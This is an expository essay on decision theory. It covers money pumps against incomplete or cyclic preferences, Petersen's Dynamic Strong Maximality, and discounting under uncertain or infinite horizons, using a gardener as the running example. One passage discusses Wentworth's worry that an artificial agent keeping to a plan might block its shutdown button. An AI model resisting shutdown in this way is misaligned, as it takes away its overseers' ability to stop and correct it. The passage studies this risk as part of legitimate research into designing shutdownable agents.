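The account that suits the gardener best is the one Gustafsson calls conservative, on which she follows her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. In the series above she never prefers to depart, because she has no preference between Late and (2, 2). Gustafsson accepts that a requirement to choose this way would block his argument. But he objects that if she doesn't prefer to follow the plan, it is hard to see why abandoning it would be irrational.

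That objection is fair against anyone who says the gardener *must* keep to the plan. But it gives her no reason to abandon the plan, and if she reliably keeps to it, she never suffers the loss. The remaining criticism is that her preferences would have allowed a bad series of choices that she doesn't make.

Honouring sunk costs seems wrong because it leads people to take a worse option. Someone who keeps watering a dying crop because the seeds were expensive gives up time she would now prefer to spend on something else. The gardener at offer 4 can't rank her options, so she gives up nothing she prefers by letting her earlier plan decide, and relying on the past in this way seems harmless.

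The economist Mark Machina thought that the past could matter even more than this. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. If the coin favours one of them, Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although tossing again would be just as fair. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. On this view, the past matters only by changing the outcomes. That seems right for the mother, but it does not settle whether the gardener may use a past plan to break a deadlock.

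Thornley thinks the dispute about rationality matters little for artificial agents. A designer needs to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and it clearly can. If training can produce this behaviour, money pumps give the agent no reason to complete its preferences.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this kind of plan-keeping into a precise rule. It builds on Strong Maximality, which rejects every option to which the agent prefers another, and then every option that the agent finds exactly as good as a rejected one. Petersen applies this to plans, which specify what to do at each later choice and after each chance event. The rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), has two parts:

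- The plan must be acceptable now, under Strong Maximality, among the plans the agent can still carry out.
- If several plans are acceptable now, the agent must not follow one that compared badly with another of them earlier.

The neighbour's two offers give the gardener three possible plans: keep Late, swap once and keep Soon, or swap twice and get the worsened Late. DSM rules out the third at the start because the first dominates it. If she swaps once, Soon and the worsened Late are both acceptable by her current preferences. But of the two remaining plans, only stopping at Soon was acceptable at the start, so she stops.

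DSM also protects her from the series of four offers. At the start, she may plan either to refuse every offer and keep Late or to wait for the third offer and take Soon. If she refuses the third offer, she must refuse the fourth too, because Soon dominated (2, 2) from the beginning. She never has to act against a preference, since the second part of the rule applies only when she has no preference between her options.

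Petersen's theorems allow the agent's preferences to be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. Preferences based on timestep dominance meet this condition.

If no chance events occur between choices, an agent that follows DSM can reconsider its plans at every step without ending up with a result it ranks below another it could have reached. Any plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out, and any plan it finds acceptable later was acceptable at the start. Petersen calls such an agent opportunistic, meaning that it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain.

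Petersen proves that the same consistency holds with chance events if the agent's preferences stay stable, it values plans by their expected results, and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backward from its last choice doesn't need the third condition. But it still needs the second part of DSM, because backward reasoning with Strong Maximality alone doesn't ensure consistency.

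The theorems apply to finite sequences, and those that include chance events assume exact probabilities. They cover the neighbour's swaps, because those involve only choices. They don't fully cover a gardener who has a range for q and learns about the lease between one choice and the next. They also don't refute Gustafsson's argument, because DSM lets past alternatives affect present choices, which his separability principle forbids.

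### Whether the gaps survive

Petersen's theorems were meant to disprove John Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow dominated strategies. Wentworth then made a different objection, that an agent following DSM picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. If an artificial agent picked a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, it might stop people from pressing the button.

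Petersen calls this worry trammelling and responds by distinguishing what an agent may choose, must choose and does choose. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards either. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

The gardener's choices across several menus would show whether she finds two options equal or has no ranking between them. Offered Soon, Late and an improved Late with totals of (0, 11), she sometimes takes Soon and sometimes the improved Late. If she found those two exactly equal, she would always choose an improved Soon with totals of (4, 4) over both. But when all three are available, she still sometimes takes the improved Late, so no complete ranking describes both patterns of choice.

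The problem is harder when new options appear unexpectedly. Suppose the gardener chooses Soon over Late, and only then learns that the neighbour will sell her a worsened Late with totals of (0, 9). If she accepts, she ends up with something worse than Late, which she could have had. To avoid this she has to refuse, even though she has no preference between the worsened Late and Soon. Petersen accepts that this is a kind of trammelling, but proves that it has a limit. Suppose all the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. If her preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, she may always choose freely among the best options of the different classes, whatever new options appear.

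For Thornley's agents, outcomes with the same horizon form a class, so the limit is useful. The gardener's options don't form such classes. Soon and Late both dominate sowing nothing, so she can compare each of them with it, but she can't compare them with each other. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that her gap will last.

Even where the gaps persist, Wentworth's worry about the shutdown button remains. If an agent loses nothing at any horizon by blocking the button, a plan to block it may be acceptable, and DSM lets the agent adopt that plan and keep to it. Petersen leaves the application to Thornley's proposal for later work. DSM protects an agent from losing out by its own standards, but some further condition is needed to keep the agent from resisting shutdown.

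### Being led round a cycle

Keeping to a plan is a less attractive defence for someone whose preferences form a cycle. For example, the person who ignored delays of up to a month prefers 12 in two months to 11 in one month, 11 in one month to 10 now, and 10 now to 12 in two months.

If she starts with 10 now and pays 0.1 for each trade, she can move to 10.9 in one month, then to 11.8 in two months, and then back to 9.7 now. Each trade looks like an improvement to her, but she ends up 0.3 worse off. One reader of Gustafsson's book objects in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* that the argument works only if she treats every trade as her last. Someone who considered the whole series would refuse the first trade.

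That is a good objection to the simple version, but *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) gives a series of offers that exploits her even if she plans ahead. Suppose she has 12 in two months, and a trader makes up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

- First, she can pay 0.1 to stop, which leaves her with 11.9 in two months.
- If she refuses, she can swap her 12 for 11 in one month.
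- If she refuses again, she can swap it for 10 now.

At the third offer, she would take the 10 now because she prefers it to 12 in two months. If she refused the second offer, she would end up with that 10, so she would take the 11 in one month instead. If she refused the first offer, she would end up with the 11, and she prefers 11.9 in two months. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays 0.1, though she could have kept the 12 by refusing all three.

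She could avoid this by keeping to a plan, but she would then have to refuse the immediate 10 at the third offer, even though she prefers it. The gardener with a preferential gap never had to refuse a preferred option. Here it seems better to change the preferences than to rely on a plan.

The rule that removes dominated options before maximising has the same weakness, because its choices among Leave, Block and Cash also form a cycle. Neutrality+ has no cycles, but it violates independence, so an agent that follows it can prefer one plan before a coin toss and another afterwards. A trader could charge the agent for switching to the first plan and again for switching to the second.

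Exact lexicographic rules need not have cycles either, and some can't lead to a sure loss. Gustafsson offers what he calls almost a money-pump argument against them. Suppose someone gives absolute priority to keeping a promise. She would give up a fixed part of her harvest to raise her chance of keeping the promise from 99.9999% to 100%, and she would give up the same amount however small the remaining risk. A trader could take that part of her harvest while providing almost nothing in return. Gustafsson admits that this is less compelling than a sure loss, and for someone who really does put the promise above everything else, the argument merely restates her priority.

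### Preferences that reverse as dates approach

Some rules rank options consistently on any one day but reverse the ranking as time passes. Suppose someone always puts payments due within the next month ahead of later ones, and otherwise takes the larger amount. She is due 10 in month 3 and can swap it for 13 in month 5. Both dates are more than a month away, so she pays 0.5 for the swap and expects to net 12.5. At month 2, the earlier payment is only a month away, so she pays another 0.5 to swap back. She nets 9 in month 3, when she could have had 10 by never swapping.

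Her preference reversed even though she learned nothing in the meantime, because she measures "within a month" from today, so the boundary between near and far moves forward as time passes. If she used a fixed calendar date, each payment would stay on the same side of it and she would not swap back. Always taking the earliest payment also avoids the reversal, since the order of two dates never changes.

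Discounting by delay can have the same effect. Suppose she divides each payment by one plus the number of years until it arrives. Today, 10 in five years is worth about 1.67 and 15 in seven years is worth about 1.88, so she prefers the 15. After five years, the 10 is worth 10 and the 15 is worth only 5, so she prefers the 10. If she discounted this way because of her chances of surviving to receive each payment, updating those chances as she survived would prevent the reversal, as it did for the gardener who learned from each renewal of her lease.

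Someone who expects her preference to reverse can refuse the first swap, which saves both fees but leaves her with the payment she now likes less. She can also plan to wait for the larger payment and keep to the plan, though this means acting against her preference in month 2. Or she can bind herself, for example by signing a contract that forbids swapping back. None of these options is a reason to give today's preference more weight than the one she will have in month 2.

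### Satisficing one stage at a time

A person can end up with a dominated result even when no trader is involved. Suppose the gardener plants two beds, one after the other, and her standard for each bed is a total of at least 2 by the end of the second year. In the first bed, a quick crop would give totals of (2, 2) and bushes would give (0, 5). The second bed has better soil for quick crops, so a quick crop there would give (3, 3). Bushes would again give (0, 5).

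| First bed | Second bed | Combined totals |
|---|---|---|
| Quick crop | Quick crop | (5, 5) |
| Quick crop | Bushes | (2, 7) |
| Bushes | Quick crop | (3, 8) |
| Bushes | Bushes | (0, 10) |

All four plans meet her standard in both beds, and neither crop dominates the other in either bed. So she can plant a quick crop in the first bed and bushes in the second, which gives her (2, 7). Swapping them would have given her (3, 8), which is better at both horizons.

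Removing dominated options at each stage doesn't help. Once she has planted the first bed with a quick crop, her choice is between (5, 5) and (2, 7), and neither dominates. She has to compare whole plans before she starts, or remember at the second bed that (2, 7) was dominated at the start, as DSM requires. Picking at each stage causes the same problem. This is a stronger reason to care about sequences than the scheming neighbour, because farmers and research groups often make one decision at a time and can lose out this way without anyone trying to exploit them.

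### What expected utility avoids

If the gardener maximises her expected total, she plants a quick crop in the first bed only if q is at most 0.4, and bushes in the second only if q is at least 0.6, so no single value of q leads her to the dominated plan. The rule also avoids cycles, because it gives every option a number, and it avoids reversals if she updates her probabilities as she learns. These are advantages over most other rules, but they depend on some assumptions.

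Her probabilities must change only in response to evidence. Suppose she puts q at 0.25 when the neighbour first visits, so she swaps Late for Soon, and at 0.4 when he returns, so she takes the worsened Late, now worth 3.6 to her. She ends up with (0, 9), like the gardener with the gap. She did nothing wrong if the landlord hinted at a renewal between the visits, because that is evidence. But if her confidence rose only because the weather improved, the neighbour could repeat these trades with her every spring.

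Her utilities must also stay the same, and she must take her later choices into account. A maximiser who looks only at the current choice may choose the best crop for this year and ruin the soil for a better one later. Finally, the rule needs a value for q. An arbitrary value would protect the gardener from the neighbour, but so would DSM, which doesn't make her act on a number she doesn't believe.

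| Rule | What can go wrong over several choices | Available repair |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality, with picking | She swaps Late for Soon and then for a worsened Late | Keep to an acceptable plan, as DSM requires |
| Remove dominated options, then maximise | She pays to stop a series of offers | Score options so that dominating ones always rank higher |
| Lexicographic rule with a threshold | She pays to stop a series of offers | Use fixed groups |
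| Time-first rule measured from today | She pays to swap and then to swap back | Measure from a fixed date |
| Exact lexicographic rule | She pays a fixed fee to remove a negligible risk | Give the first criterion a large but finite weight |
| Neutrality+ | The agent changes its choice after a coin toss | Bind the agent to its choice before the toss |
| Satisficing at each stage | Her combined totals are dominated | Apply the standard to whole, non-dominated plans |
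| Expected utility | She makes the same losing swaps if q drifts without evidence | Change q only on evidence, and plan ahead |

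## When the horizon's probabilities are unknown or there is no last period

Maximising her expected total protects the gardener from trades that leave her worse off only if she has a value for q and keeps to it. She often has no evidence for any single value, and people who plan over decades or centuries have even less evidence to work with. Economists usually frame these long-term choices in terms of a discount rate. A yearly rate of r gives a discount factor d = 1/(1 + r), the weight on a payment a year away relative to the same payment now. If the only reason to discount is that the lease might end, d is the yearly chance of renewal.

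Economists disagree widely about the discount rate. Chambers and Echenique, in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, describe a survey in which Martin Weitzman asked over 2,000 economists what rate they would use for long-term projects. The answers averaged 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. When he asked 50 of the most eminent economists, they disagreed just as much.

### Ruling out some discount rates

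People who can't agree on a discount rate may still agree that some rates are too high or too low. Foster and Mitra (2003), in *Ranking Investment Projects*, compare a project that costs 6 now and pays 8 next year with one that costs 2 and pays 3. The larger project costs 4 more now and pays 5 more next year, so it is better when the discount factor d is above 0.8. It can't dominate, because it is behind at the start. But if everyone agrees that the rate is above 1% and below 25%, then d lies between 0.8 and 0.99, and everyone prefers the larger project. Agreeing on a range of rates can therefore be enough to choose a larger-later option that doesn't dominate.

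With more than two periods, checking only the two ends of the range isn't enough. Suppose one option is ahead by 8.075 in the first period, behind by 18 in the second and ahead by 10 in the third. It is better at d = 0.8 and at d = 0.99, but worse at d = 0.9.

Foster and Mitra give a test that covers every positive constant rate. For three periods with differences c₀, c₁ and c₂ (first option minus second), the first option is better at every such rate if none of c₀, 2c₀ + c₁ and c₀ + c₁ + c₂ is negative and at least one is positive. The earlier streams Ends and Middle differ by 1, −2 and 1, which gives 1, 0 and 0, so Ends is better than Middle at every positive constant rate.

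An option can fail this test and still be better at every rate. For example, differences of 2, −5 and 5 give sums of 2, −1 and 2. Adding an empty fourth period and using the corresponding sums for four periods gives 2, 1, 1 and 2, so the option passes. Foster and Mitra prove that an option that is better at every rate will always pass once enough empty periods are added, though differences of 1, −6, 10 and 1 need sixteen of them. To test a limited range of rates, one first rescales the differences so that the lowest discount factor in the range becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the two-project example, −4 and 5 become 0 and 0.95, and the larger project passes.

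Chambers and Echenique explain these rankings as repeated impatience. Getting 1 a period earlier is an improvement, written (1, −1). Getting that improvement a period earlier is also an improvement, and (1, −1, 0) minus (0, 1, −1) is (1, −2, 1), the difference between Ends and Middle. They prove that combinations of such steps account for every ranking on which all constant rates agree. If d must lie between a and b, delaying a good stream by one period multiplies its value by a number between a and b, which gives further rankings. *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters* (Chambers and Echenique, 2020) characterises the comparisons on which all discount factors in any given interval agree.

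Narrowing the range helps most under Maximality, because each new ranking can rule out an option. Troffaes notes that Maximality and E-admissibility leave fewer options as beliefs become more definite, whereas a worst-case rule usually selects a single option even for someone who knows nothing. The range must still be justified separately. Rates between 1% and 25% might suit a government, but a gardener whose landlord has an even chance of renewing the lease has a d of 0.5.

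### Averages and worst cases

When people's discount factors differ within the range, they can average them or judge each option by the factor that gives it the lowest value. Chambers and Echenique show which assumptions lead to each rule.

The averaging rule gives each discount factor a weight and values a payment at each date by the weighted average of its present values under those factors. Apart from two technical conditions, the rule follows from two assumptions. The first is that a stream worth more than another under every discount factor must rank higher. The second is that adding the same stream to both options must never change their order.

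Under the worst-case rule, one calculates a stream's value at each discount factor d, multiplies it by 1 − d so that a steady income of 1 is always worth 1, and takes the lowest result. This rule keeps the first assumption but weakens the second, which now applies only when one adds the same amount to every period. The rule also reflects a preference for smoother streams. Chambers and Echenique illustrate the difference with a decision-maker who considers discount factors of 0.2 and 0.8.

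| Stream | Value at d = 0.2 | Value at d = 0.8 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0.064 | 0.256 | 0.064 |
| (5, 1, 0) | 4.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| (5, 0, 2) | 4.064 | 1.256 | 1.256 |

The decision-maker prefers 1 in the second period to 2 in the third. If both options also pay 5 in the first period, the preference reverses, because the worst case is now the discount factor that gives the first period less weight. Levi's rule had a similar fault, since an unrelated payment could change the gardener's choice.

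Some people would welcome such reversals when the periods are generations. Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies* discusses someone who would take 4 from the first generation to give 4 to the second if the second is badly off, but not if it already has 1,000. Averaging doesn't allow for this preference. The example is persuasive if the numbers are incomes, but less so if they are utilities that already reflect how much a poor generation gains from extra income.

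The gardener has another reason to be wary of the worst-case rule. If d is her chance of renewal, a steady income is worth more to her when renewal is more likely, so she shouldn't multiply by 1 − d. Without that multiplication, the lowest chance of renewal is always the worst case, as long as no option has later costs. The rule then amounts to maximising expected utility with the most pessimistic belief she takes seriously.

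The published version of the theory, Chambers and Echenique (2018), includes a compromise for people who are unsure how to weight the discount factors. They calculate a stream's average value under each of several sets of weights and judge the stream by the lowest result. The gardener could use this method, again without the 1 − d, if she knew that her landlord was one of two types but had only a range for the probability of each.

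### Why the lowest rate matters most in the long run

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argues that someone who is unsure of the discount rate should average the discount factors, not the rates. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. With continuous compounding, 1,000 in 100 years is worth about 368 today at 1% and about 0.9 at 7%. The average of these values is about 184, whereas discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only about 18.

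| Years until payment | Average present value of 1,000 | Effective yearly rate | Share of value from the 1% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 701 | 3.6% | 65% |
| 50 | 318 | 2.3% | 95% |
| 100 | 184 | 1.7% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 68 | 1.3% | over 99.9% |

The effective rate falls because the 7% case soon contributes almost nothing. Weitzman proves that the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate as the delay grows. A payment in 100 years still keeps less than a fifth of its value, but moving it from year 100 to year 101 reduces its present value by only about another 1%.

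The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging future values gives the opposite result. Over 100 years, 1 grows to 2.7 at 1% and to 1,097 at 7%. The average is 550, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%, and this rate rises as the horizon lengthens. So an investor can't decide which average to use from uncertainty about interest rates alone.

The gardener can set this dispute aside if she discounts only for the risk of losing her plot. Averaging discount factors is then the ordinary way to calculate her chance of still having the plot, as it was with the patient and impatient landlords.

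She can therefore maximise expected utility without settling on one hazard, but she still has to give each a probability. Over very long periods, the answer can depend on the probability she is least confident about. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to a hazard of only 0.1% a year and splits the rest equally between 1% and 7%. The 0.1% hazard then accounts for over 99% of her chance of keeping the plot for 1,000 years. If she had given that hazard a 2% chance instead, a payment in year 1,000 would be worth nearly twice as much to her.

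### When a group averages its members' discount factors

Averaging causes a different problem when the discount factors belong to several people. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives an example in which Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They choose together by adding their discounted utilities.

When Constantine and Patience are offered 10 today or 15 tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10. If both payments are a day further off, they compare 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 with 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 and plan to wait for the 15. The next day, they face the first choice again and take the 10. Neither would change plans alone, because Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15.

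Jackson and Yariv prove that this happens whenever a group adds up the discounted utilities of people with different discount factors. Their main theorem is that any group ranking that comes from a smooth utility function and respects unanimous preferences can be time consistent, in their sense, only if it follows one member's preferences and ignores everyone else's. They also show that majority voting has a different fault, in that it can produce cycles.

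They also ran an experiment in which people chose payments for others with different discount factors. About three quarters of these planners favoured the present, as Constantine and Patience do, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Just under a third acted as if they were maximising only the sum of the payoffs, while the rest also seemed to care about inequality.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv combine two requirements. A group is time consistent in the ordinary sense if it doesn't abandon its plans, and time invariant if it ranks future streams the same way whatever the date. A group that averages different discount factors can have either property but not both.

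To stick to its plans, the group must change its members' weights over time. Each day, it multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, and after one day Constantine has 5/13 and Patience has 8/13. They then value 15 tomorrow at about 10.3 today, so they wait for it as planned. But after ten days, Patience has over 99% of the weight.

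Constantine loses his say as time passes, which may seem unfair. Millner and Heal answer that the changing weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each person's utility over the whole period, including the part already past. Fixing the weights this way is reasonable for a couple dividing a joint fund. When each generation makes its own decisions, though, Millner and Heal think it is more realistic to expect the same weights at every date.

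A gardener who averages over possible landlords updates by the same formula, but she has a better reason to do so, because each renewal is evidence about her landlord, whereas Constantine and Patience learn nothing from the passing of a day. Expected utility therefore avoids these reversals when the different discount factors represent one person's uncertainty about the horizon. If they represent different people's impatience, the group must either change its members' weights or sometimes break its plans.

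### Streams with no end

Even when the last period is unknown, a steady harvest has a finite expected total if the yearly risk of losing the lease is constant. The total becomes infinite if the harvest is certain to continue forever, or if its utility grows as fast as the chance of survival falls. For example, an income of 1 a year forever and an income of 2 a year forever both have infinite totals. Timestep dominance ranks the second above the first because the second is ahead at every finite horizon, but dominance again leaves many pairs unranked.

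Economists often use the overtaking criterion, which ranks one stream above another if its running total is greater in every period after some point. Invest yields (0, 10, 10, …) and Spend yields (1, 0, 0, …), so Invest's total is behind in the first period and ahead from the second onward. Overtaking means that everyone who is sure the problem will last beyond a certain date agrees on which stream is better, because the same stream is ahead at every horizon after that date.

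That date may be very far away. A stream that loses 1,000 a year for a million years and then gains 1 a year forever overtakes doing nothing, but only after another billion years. Someone who follows the overtaking criterion gives the distant future a kind of absolute priority. That makes sense only if the stream never ends, and even a small constant risk of ending would make this stream much worse than doing nothing.

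Overtaking also doesn't help the trustees who could spend their fund's income each year and keep the capital. Suppose the fund is worth 100 and grows by 4% a year. If they start now, they can spend 4 a year forever. If they first save everything for 18 years, they can then spend about 8.1 a year, and from year 36 onwards they will have spent more in total than if they had started now. A longer delay would also overtake that plan, so every starting date is worse than some later one, as with EverBetter Wine.

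If the trustees' preferences follow the overtaking criterion, then for every plan there is another they prefer, so Maximality permits none. If they prefer one plan to another only when the first dominates the second, Maximality permits every starting date and rules out only never spending. They could also satisfice by requiring a total of at least 4 for every year that has passed. This standard selects starting now, but the trustees would have to explain why 4 a year is enough.

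### Average reward

A simpler way to get a finite number is to divide the running total by the number of periods so far and find the value this approaches as the periods continue. That value is the stream's average reward, and using it is like comparing jobs by their daily rate, but for work that never ends. It suits a worker whose work is certain to continue forever.

Payments in any finite stretch of time don't affect the long-run average. For the stream (1, 0, 0, …), the average after t periods is 1/t, which approaches 0. A stream of zeros also has a long-run average of 0, so the two tie even though the first dominates the second, and they would still tie if the first payment were a million.

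Some streams have no long-run average reward. Suppose a stream pays 1 for one period, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, with each stretch twice as long as the last. Its average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so it never settles. One can instead use the lowest value to which the average keeps returning, but that adds another worst-case judgement.

Average reward therefore works better as the first step of a lexicographic rule than as a complete rule. Unlike exact first-year harvests, averages often tie, because any two streams that differ in only finitely many periods have the same average. The rule still needs a second criterion to separate tied streams.

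### Discount factors close to 1

In 1962 David Blackwell proposed a way to use discounting without choosing a discount factor. A plan is Blackwell optimal if it has the greatest discounted value at every discount factor above some threshold below 1. The stream (1, 0, 0, …) is worth 1 at every discount factor and the stream of zeros is worth 0, so this criterion ranks the first above the second. Blackwell proved that a Blackwell optimal plan exists in any decision problem with finitely many states and actions in which the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.

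Blackwell's criterion can also rank streams that the overtaking criterion can't. Suppose one fund, Odd, pays (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and another, Even, pays (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …).

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd's payment | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Even's payment | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Difference in running totals | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

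The lead changes every period, so neither fund overtakes the other. They also have the same average reward, 1 a period. But the discounted value of Odd minus that of Even is

1 − 2d + 2d² − 2d³ + … = 1 − 2d/(1 + d) = (1 − d)/(1 + d).

This is positive for every d below 1, so Odd is better at every constant discount rate. Its advantage is about 0.053 at d = 0.9 and about 0.005 at d = 0.99.

The probabilities of the horizons explain the result. Odd is ahead by 1 if the payments stop after an odd number of periods, and Even is ahead by 1 if they stop after an even number. With a constant chance d of continuing, stopping after one period is slightly more likely than after two, after three than after four, and so on. The chance of an odd number is 1/(1 + d) and the chance of an even number is d/(1 + d), a difference of (1 − d)/(1 + d).

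The result can change if the chance of continuing isn't constant. If the funds paid out in two-year contracts and could stop only at the end of one, someone who knew this would choose Even. So Blackwell's criterion relies on the same kind of assumption as the ranking of Ends above Middle.

Arthur Veinott showed in 1969 how to reach Blackwell's criterion through a series of lexicographic comparisons. When the discount rate r is small, one can often write the difference between two streams' discounted values as

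a/r + b + cr + …

The first number, a, is the difference in average reward. If a is zero, one looks at b, which measures any lasting difference in totals. If b is also zero, one looks at c, which depends on when the payments arrive, and so on.

| Comparison | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest minus Spend | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, …) minus zeros | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Odd minus Even | 0 | 0 | ½ |

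Invest is better on the first comparison, the single-payment stream on the second, and Odd on the third. In the problems for which Blackwell proved his theorem, a finite number of comparisons is always enough to find an optimal plan.

The gardener should use this approach only if her lease is very likely to continue. Suppose she can pay 1,000 now to gain 1 in every later year. Paying gives a higher average reward, so it wins on the first comparison. But the expected gain exceeds the cost only if her chance of renewal each year is above 99.9%. Blackwell's criterion doesn't include a threshold for how close to 1 the discount factor has to be, so she would still have to check that her chance of renewal was high enough.

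There may also be no Blackwell-optimal plan when there are infinitely many options. The best day to open the EverBetter Wine keeps getting later as the daily risk of death approaches zero, so no day is best at every discount factor close to 1.

Neutrality+ also needs shrinking weights if any number of periods is possible. With equal weights, Spend and Invest both score infinity, because even Spend totals 1 at every horizon. Designers could make each horizon's weight a fixed fraction of the one before, and Invest would then score higher if that fraction were more than one eleventh. This is the same threshold as for a constant chance of survival, so the designers would in effect be choosing a discount factor for the agent. The lexicographic rule that compares final totals first can't be applied at all to an endless stream, because the stream has no final total.

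### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Trustees who care equally about every generation may object to discounting at all. They might instead ask for a ranking of all endless streams that meets three conditions.

- It is complete and transitive.
- If one stream is at least as good as another in every period and better in some, it ranks higher.
- Swapping the utilities of two periods makes no difference.

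The last condition makes the ranking impartial between periods. Swapping any finite number of entries leaves a stream's rank unchanged, but this can't hold for every possible rearrangement. For example, improving the second period of (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which must rank higher. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so the first can be rearranged into the second by moving infinitely many entries, and full impartiality would rank them equally.

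Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that rankings with all three properties exist. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume they can make infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them. The proof doesn't produce a ranking anyone could use.

William Zame (2007) proved that no complete ranking of all endless streams that satisfies the last two conditions is measurable, which means roughly that the set of pairs it ranks is too irregular to have a well-defined size. Luc Lauwers (2010) proved that any such ranking would yield a non-Ramsey set. Mathematicians can't construct either kind of set without the axiom of choice, so every ranking that satisfies the two conditions is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly.

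Gustafsson compares a finite mind to a calculator, which needs only a procedure for adding. This analogy is weakened because no explicit procedure exists for comparing all endless streams impartially. Someone who wants to be impartial therefore has a good reason to accept preferential gaps, and Maximality is designed for people who have them.

The gardener needn't treat all years alike, because she is less likely to reach later ones. Her expected totals rank every pair of options as long as the totals are finite. Impartial trustees could also avoid the problem if they compared only streams that eventually settle into a repeating pattern. They could rank these first by average reward and then by Veinott's second number, which would satisfy all three conditions. Odd and Even would then tie, because the two funds differ only in the timing of their payments.
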